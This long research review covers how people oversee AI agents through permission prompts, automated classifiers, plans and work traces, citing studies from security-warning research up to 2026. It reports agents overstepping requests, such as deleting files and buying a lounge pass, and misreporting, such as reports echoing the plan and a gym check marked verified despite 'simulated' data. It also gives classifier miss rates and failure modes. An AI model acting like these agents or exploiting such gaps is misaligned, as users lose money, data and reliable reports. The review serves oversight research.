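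Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then tested the same commands on "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and allows or blocks them. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

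The classifier alone caught 937 commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped six more, for a total of 943.

In the laboratory, the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, because a destructive command put nobody's files at risk. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

The company was also evaluating its own product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

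In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but as explained earlier, we can't tell from that rate whether they are careless. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be right, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A programmer might turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and the agent then only has to revise it.

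Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them all, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

### How much of this is fatigue?

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them.

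Research on security warnings found a similar decline years earlier. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students had to avoid any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they passed a quiz on this rule before they started. The analysis covers 102 students.

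At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning design kept changing rejected 76%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, so attention can fade even when warnings are infrequent. Attention recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, but not enough to prevent the decline.

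Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something that a person meets repeatedly. Vance and colleagues favour the explanation that the brain compares each warning with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention if they match. Their brain scans show weaker responses to repeated warnings, as do those in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020). Vance and colleagues also review an earlier study in which people clicked quickly through identical messages before the text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, almost the same share as in Anthropic's experiment.

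Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which familiarity with routine notifications made people less responsive to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or people had to respond to them in a different way. An agent that uses the same box and button to request a file search and a deletion probably makes the deletion easier to miss.

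However, fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the testers' approvals, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when the commands came early. Some testers may have brought habits from their own work, since the students' attention declined over weeks and only partly recovered between days. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of repetition, because testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been less careful from the start.

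### Prompts that tell the user too little

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision; some reports involved both. Where the reports made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% of it was permanent.

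One example is a prompt to run a script called setup.py. It looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An experienced programmer could read the prompt carefully and still not learn which files the script will change.

People are more likely to post about dramatic losses than about harmful actions they stopped, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often permission prompts fail. The reports do show that prompts can fail for reasons other than inattention. Some users turn prompts off, and Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice largely to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

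*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only a request to allow "this action". Products use more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, mainly for file edits.

Approving an unclear prompt without reading it can be a reasonable choice. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the user €400. If reading a clear prompt catches 80% of harmful actions, reading it is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × €400 = €0.32. If reading an unclear one catches 10%, it is worth €0.04. For a programmer whose time is worth €60 an hour, that justifies spending about 19 seconds on the clear prompt and less than three on the unclear one. Spending longer is justified if the agent can reach a company's customer database, where one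 mistake might cost far more than €400.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed another 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

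Most said they save their attention for risky requests, and 77% look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This strategy depends on spotting risky requests at a glance, but people have to read at least part of a prompt to know that it deserves a closer look. Anthropic's testers mostly missed a command meant to be obvious.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete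 data or read a password without leaving any sign in the code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who use agents for more ambitious work may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about problems makes people careless. But the survey gives no reason to expect that awareness alone will fix the problem.

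Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the most serious types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the changes give people something concrete to check. It may also be that conscientious developers are more likely both to inspect changes and to refuse such actions.

All these figures are self-reported and may be as unreliable as the reports of the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or time pressure. An assistant could learn from a tired user's clicks that it may delete files without asking, even though the user never decided to allow that. Automatic approval also becomes more common as people gain experience, so old clicks are an even less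 reliable guide to what they want.

### A day with a simulated assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people more like the traveller. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

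One group decided whether to approve each action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and referred ten to the user. People in the third group wrote their own standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
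|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

Users with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them, while people who decided on each action individually allowed only 40%. Yan had reason to expect the standing rules to protect people better, since a rule could settle a question before the agent raised it. But 114 of the 140 rules were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow", so most of the overreach went back to the user.

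If the group with rules had approved prompts at that lower rate, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than any other group. Its poor result therefore came mainly from the prompts people approved during the day. Yan can't say why they approved so many more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

The model's review was better than the 53.9% suggests. It referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, but people approved 46% of them. In this group, seven prompts in ten were for overreach, compared with seven in 18 when people saw every action, yet people were no more likely to refuse the bad actions. This may be partly because the prompts described each action the same way in every group, so they didn't tell users that the model had found anything wrong. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped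 all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed.

People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that judged these designs by how much control users felt would have missed that one of them let through 50% more overreach.

The study has a single author, and nobody's money or data was at risk. It assigned participants to groups at random at first, but put all later recruits in the group with rules. Among participants who joined before this change, rules blocked 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, compared with an adjusted gap of 20 points in the full sample. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although only 16 people in the earlier sample wrote rules. The gap between rules and model review is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant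 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the "overreach" was also fairly harmless. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

These people refused a far larger share of bad actions than the 13.6% refused in Anthropic's experiment, even though a lounge pass is much less dangerous. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their only task. They also had possible reasons to refuse more than a third of the actions. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes, but the comparison suggests that people working under easier conditions can do much better than the testers did.

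### Approving the plan

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Commercial products often leave people to choose between constant prompts and automated review that they can't inspect. The main alternatives would change the traveller's errand as follows:

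| Design | What the traveller does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | Agrees once to "buy Sunday's seat, then cancel Friday's" | Sunday's fare rises and the assistant picks a different flight |
| Ask only about serious actions | Approves the payment and the cancellation | The assistant treats a change to the return leg as minor |
| Undo | Checks the result and reverses any mistake | The airline won't restore the cancelled ticket |
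| Classifier | Does nothing unless the classifier blocks a step | The classifier takes "move my flight" as permission to buy an upgrade |

With a plan, the traveller makes one decision instead of many and can see whether the steps are in the right order, which a prompt about the cancellation alone would not show.

But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. These developers were more likely than the others to want the agent to check in when it departed from its plan (59% against 34%). Approving a plan therefore gives limited protection unless something compares the agent's later actions with the plan.

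One remedy is to ask users to confirm a few steps during a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, when an early mistake might mean starting the task again. The preference doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes this way.

### Asking only about actions that matter

An agent can also sort its actions by how much harm they might do and whether anyone can reverse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

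1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can inspect them and restore earlier versions.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

Programmers' own priorities are similar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. But the type of action can be a poor guide to its risk. Deleting a file that has a backup matters less than deleting the only copy. Reading changes nothing, yet 62% would never let an agent read sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action.

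The earlier rule for when to check also gives a rough idea of when to ask. With the same figures, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about €21. A prompt is therefore worthwhile before cancelling a €400 ticket, but not before choosing a seat if the traveller could reverse a wrong choice with €5 worth of effort.

Simple permission categories are often too broad. In Yan's experiment, "spending money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose. A traveller might allow the assistant to pay one airline up to €50 for a flight change and require it to ask about anything else.

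Broad categories only partly explain why people avoided firm rules. Every attempt to access private information in the experiment was overreach, but people couldn't know that in advance. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" for that category and only ten chose "never".

Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that decided nothing, but programmers who write rules for Claude Code tend to allow too much. About 43% of its command-line users have rules that let it run anything in a general programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on.

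A person or a tool also has to sort actions into types. Yan built an AI tool that categorized agents' functions based on the functions' descriptions, then simulated what would happen if a user set each type of action to "never". The tool failed to block 14% of the functions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Making mistakes reversible

If an action is easy to undo, the user can decide after seeing the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files have changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. The user must still approve access to sensitive files before the agent reads them, because reading a password can't be undone.

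One test of the new file system used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting script that also deleted documentation. Without the file system, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. It treated the changes as normal in the remaining three, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with the file system and 0.9 times without it, and completed about as many tasks either way.

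Software answered the prompts in these tests instead of people, so we don't know how many users would have rejected the last three sets of changes. After a setup script overwrote configuration files in one of those tasks, the agent judged the new contents to be what an installation should produce, and a user in a hurry might well agree.

Undo also works better for files than for most errands, because an assistant can't take back an email that somebody has read. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. It also helps to take the reversible step first. If the airline fully refunds new bookings cancelled within a day, the assistant can buy the Sunday seat and let the traveller check it before it cancels Friday's flight.

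### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

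OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer answers approval requests that would otherwise go to a person, but it does not expand what the agent can do without review. OpenAI reports that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In internal use, it approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed. OpenAI tested safety separately on artificial cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

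Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, assessing how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

These users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits. The rates also depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the system flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. This is possible because automatic sessions can run longer, giving the agent more time to do something worth flagging. The data support the experiment's conclusion that automatic review is safer, but less strongly than the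 size of the gap suggests.

The classifier's mistakes matter more to a user than its average advantage. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite their history. Similar errors could easily occur in everyday errands, where people's short instructions leave much unsaid.

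The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be justified. Users who came to expect false alarms might start to override the blocks by habit and again approve actions they should refuse.

A more basic objection is that users must now decide how far to trust the classifier, with little evidence to judge it by. They can see what it blocks but may not notice a harmful action it allows. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier missed 17% of those, it would let one through about every 5,900 actions. After months without trouble, an ordinary user would still have almost no idea whether the miss rate was 5% or 30%, so users have to rely on the company's figures.

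Independent evidence is limited. Yan cites a stress test in which outside researchers found that automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded deliberately ambiguous instructions. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

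Anthropic says that automatic review may be worse than manual review for people who check every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. This is sensible, but users may find it hard to tell whether they are careful enough to be better off with manual review. Nearly half of the practitioners in the October survey said they read permission requests carefully, but nobody tested whether they did.

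In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. Its published results cover only coding, so they don't show how well the classifier judges a flight change or a message to a landlord.

Willison would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm. Similarly, a spending cap would limit what the assistant could spend even if both the classifier and the traveller missed an expensive mistake, though it would not stop the assistant from cancelling Friday's ticket.

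## Can users find the errors in an agent's plan or in the record of its work?

Many agents show a plan before they start and a record of their work when they finish, which gives users two chances to catch a mistake without watching every step. Programmers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but that figure doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the flawed ones. The evidence below comes from agents that take actions, although many of their tasks end in an answer rather than a booking or purchase.

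### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, and good for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

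Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They scored 1 for calibrated trust if they trusted a plan that the researchers rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one rated lower, and 0 otherwise. Across the four groups, average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the tasks with flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on those with good plans.

It might seem that people judged the good plans well and the flawed ones badly, but they mostly just said yes. The scores of the 63 people who could only watch show how many of them trusted each plan:

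| Task | Plan's rating, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of the group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a good one. Someone who trusted all six plans would score 0.50 overall, and the group averaged 0.51.

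The currency task shows how a flaw can escape a careful reader. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades in one numbered step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A person who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but participants had to remember it and notice that it applied.

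The score is also weak because a plan's rating doesn't determine whether the task will succeed. The agent usually got the right result in the credit card task, yet people who trusted its plan were counted as wrong. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as right, even though the agent then nearly always chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

Letting people edit the plans did not improve their calibration. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.4 and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the ratings of all three good plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When people could edit the alarm plan but not intervene later, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Participants deleted steps about twice as often as they added them. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have deleted steps the agent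 needed, but the totals don't show which edits made the plans worse.

Letting participants correct the agent's actions as it worked helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. More than three quarters of these participants still ended up with the wrong trip, although they could have rejected the agent's choice of itinerary.

A newer model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain. The incentives were also weak. Participants earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the trades involved no real money.

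### The price of an aquarium ticket

After an agent finishes, the user can compare the result with the trace, the record of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace describes each action in text, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots.

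In the first study, participants ran three errands at the same time. For one, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. Of 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three users noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

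The mistake is easy to miss, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $250. Four visits would cost 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) = $440, so the passes save $190. If the agent guesses $20 for the five-year-old, it gets 4 × $100 = $400 and reports a saving of $150. A user who checks the method and the arithmetic will find both correct and accept an answer that is $40 too low.

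The agent also made choices that nobody had asked it to make. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and residents of Washington State paid less. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had specified something else, so more attempts might have failed under a stricter standard.

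The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the trace.

Some users saw a warning sign and continued anyway. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but still decided to trust it.

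### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries for the second study:

- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A checklist set out what had to be true for the answer to be correct and whether the agent had confirmed it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

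Participants saw an answer with one of these summaries and judged whether it was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. If the flowchart and the checklist were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs about one time in seven. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer with the checklist, partly because they found it disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often. The extra time may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

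Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured by the amount of evidence shown, including one who wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Participants caught errors least often with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process.

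### A better display with the same number of catches

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement that the agent had confirmed, a yellow question mark one that it couldn't confirm, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the GPT-4o used in the second study.

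| | Original trace | New design | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new design, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. The difference is therefore about two thirds of a standard deviation, or 0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

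The confidence intervals are wide because the samples are small. The new design might have made people much faster at catching errors or no faster, and it might have substantially improved their accuracy or reduced it. Only the interval for people's confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That result depends on 11 missed errors with each display, and the calculation ignores that some of these misses came from the same person.

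The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the new design, the same number as with the other display, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

The clearer display may also have made people's doubts less useful for spotting errors. With the original trace, people who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a reason to look again. With the new design, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence was no longer a sign of error, though a larger study would need to confirm this pattern.

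Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They prepared the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

### Why a reasonable process proves so little

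People often judge a plan or a trace by asking whether the agent did what they would have done. This can expose a missing step or a poor source, and some participants found errors that way. But it works only if the process looks odd more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable process should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. If the user instead had a check that 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones passed, they should raise their estimate to 83% for an answer that passed.

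The aquarium agent's method of finding the prices, adding them up and subtracting was sensible. But one of the prices was a guess, and checking the method could not have shown that.

He and colleagues also suggest that plausible plans misled their participants, one of whom wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly, for example by showing people the same wrong answer with a tidy process and with a messy one. Participants may also have decided first and mentioned the process afterwards because the form asked for a reason.

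### Tests with newer tools and planted errors

Perhaps people would catch more errors if they could work with the evidence instead of reading about it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong place in the search box and correct it. Users also have less to read, because in the 96 agent runs the paper analysed, only three of the about 12 steps in an average run contained evidence for the answer.

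Fourteen people checked eight finished tasks, including one about museum passes much like the aquarium question. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 seconds with an ordinary list of links and steps. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the tool. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people only checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

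People were again faster and more confident but not reliably more accurate. However, the confidence averages combine right and wrong answers, so some of the increase may have been justified.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six small programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, yet participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

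Participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time went on the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. It may therefore be more useful to ask users how they checked the work than how sure they are.

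People readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail. Seeing such a failure made them more alert to hidden defects only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail, and the users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Users who had encountered a failure considered it easier to notice than other users did, but people can only report failures they noticed.

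### What the trace contains and what the report leaves out

Many errors are visible in the record of an agent's work before they do any harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became apparent. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In one case, an agent assigned to verify the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A user who noticed that word would have known to doubt the result, but it would have been easy to miss in a long record.

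Most people will read the agent's final report instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with the logs of thousands of coding sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But reports were almost as complete when developers later had to correct the code as when they didn't, so a user can't detect trouble from how much a report covers.

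When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. This matters for a user who approves a plan and later reads a report that matches it. The match may look like a second, independent confirmation when the agent has partly repeated its plan. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so it can't show how often a user would be misled. (Some reports also contain plainly false claims, which are a matter of the agent's own conduct.)

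Agents often check their own work, and a trace may show the outcome as a pass or a fail. According to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), these checks were right about 93% of the time on average when they flagged an error, but they also passed many wrong results. Users therefore have good reason to take a fail seriously and give a pass much less weight. Most displays probably encourage the opposite, because a row of passes suggests that users can stop reading.

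### What a useful record would show

Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI particularly valued the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. The list can reveal choices that a user would be unlikely to guess. For example, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington State when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box. It consistently assumed that they lived in the state when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which showed all its prices on one page.

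People also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. One participant preferred the checklist because the other two summaries didn't show that anything was missing. For the aquarium, "youth price not found, estimated at $20" would have shown the user what to look up. A missing source can be just as informative. In one run that Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined, the agent relied on memory to name the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum. Their tool would have no page to show for that answer, which should prompt the user to check it.

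These ideas are promising but unproven. The final design in the Magentic-UI studies listed both assumptions and unconfirmed requirements, but people did not catch more errors with it. The researchers wrote the lists themselves, and software that compiled them automatically would leave out some assumptions. Two participants were suspicious when a list was very short.

The third improvement is to compare the result with something the agent didn't write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. For the traveller's rebooking, a record on these lines might contain:

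| Type of entry | Example | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by an outside source | Sunday seat booked, with a link to the airline's booking page | Open the page and read the date |
| Looked for but not found | No page showed the return leg after the change | Look up the return leg before travelling |
| Assumption | The new fare has no checked bag, because the request didn't mention luggage | Add the suitcase |
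| Claim without a check | "Refund requested", with no confirmation from the airline | Ask the airline |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations could add a second reviewer for consequential actions. That might help less than expected, since the pairs of students in the flight simulator made as many errors as students working alone.

The traveller can save effort by checking the airline's confirmation before reading the agent's trace. With the earlier figures for a €400 booking, opening the confirmation costs €0.50 and saves €9.60 on average. Reading the trace would cost about €3.80 and save about €6.50 if it took 230 seconds and caught 13 errors in 24. After the confirmation has been checked, the trace is most useful for details that may not be in it, such as the suitcase.

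## When do people trust these systems too little, and does experience correct it?

A traveller who rebooks every flight by hand doesn't have to review an AI system's actions or approve them, but may be missing out on useful help. In most experiments on under-trust, people received forecasts or answers. The evidence on actions comes from surveys about what people would delegate and from records of how programmers use a coding agent.

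### Dropping the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced much of it to people seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people used business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how accurate they were, some made 15 of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

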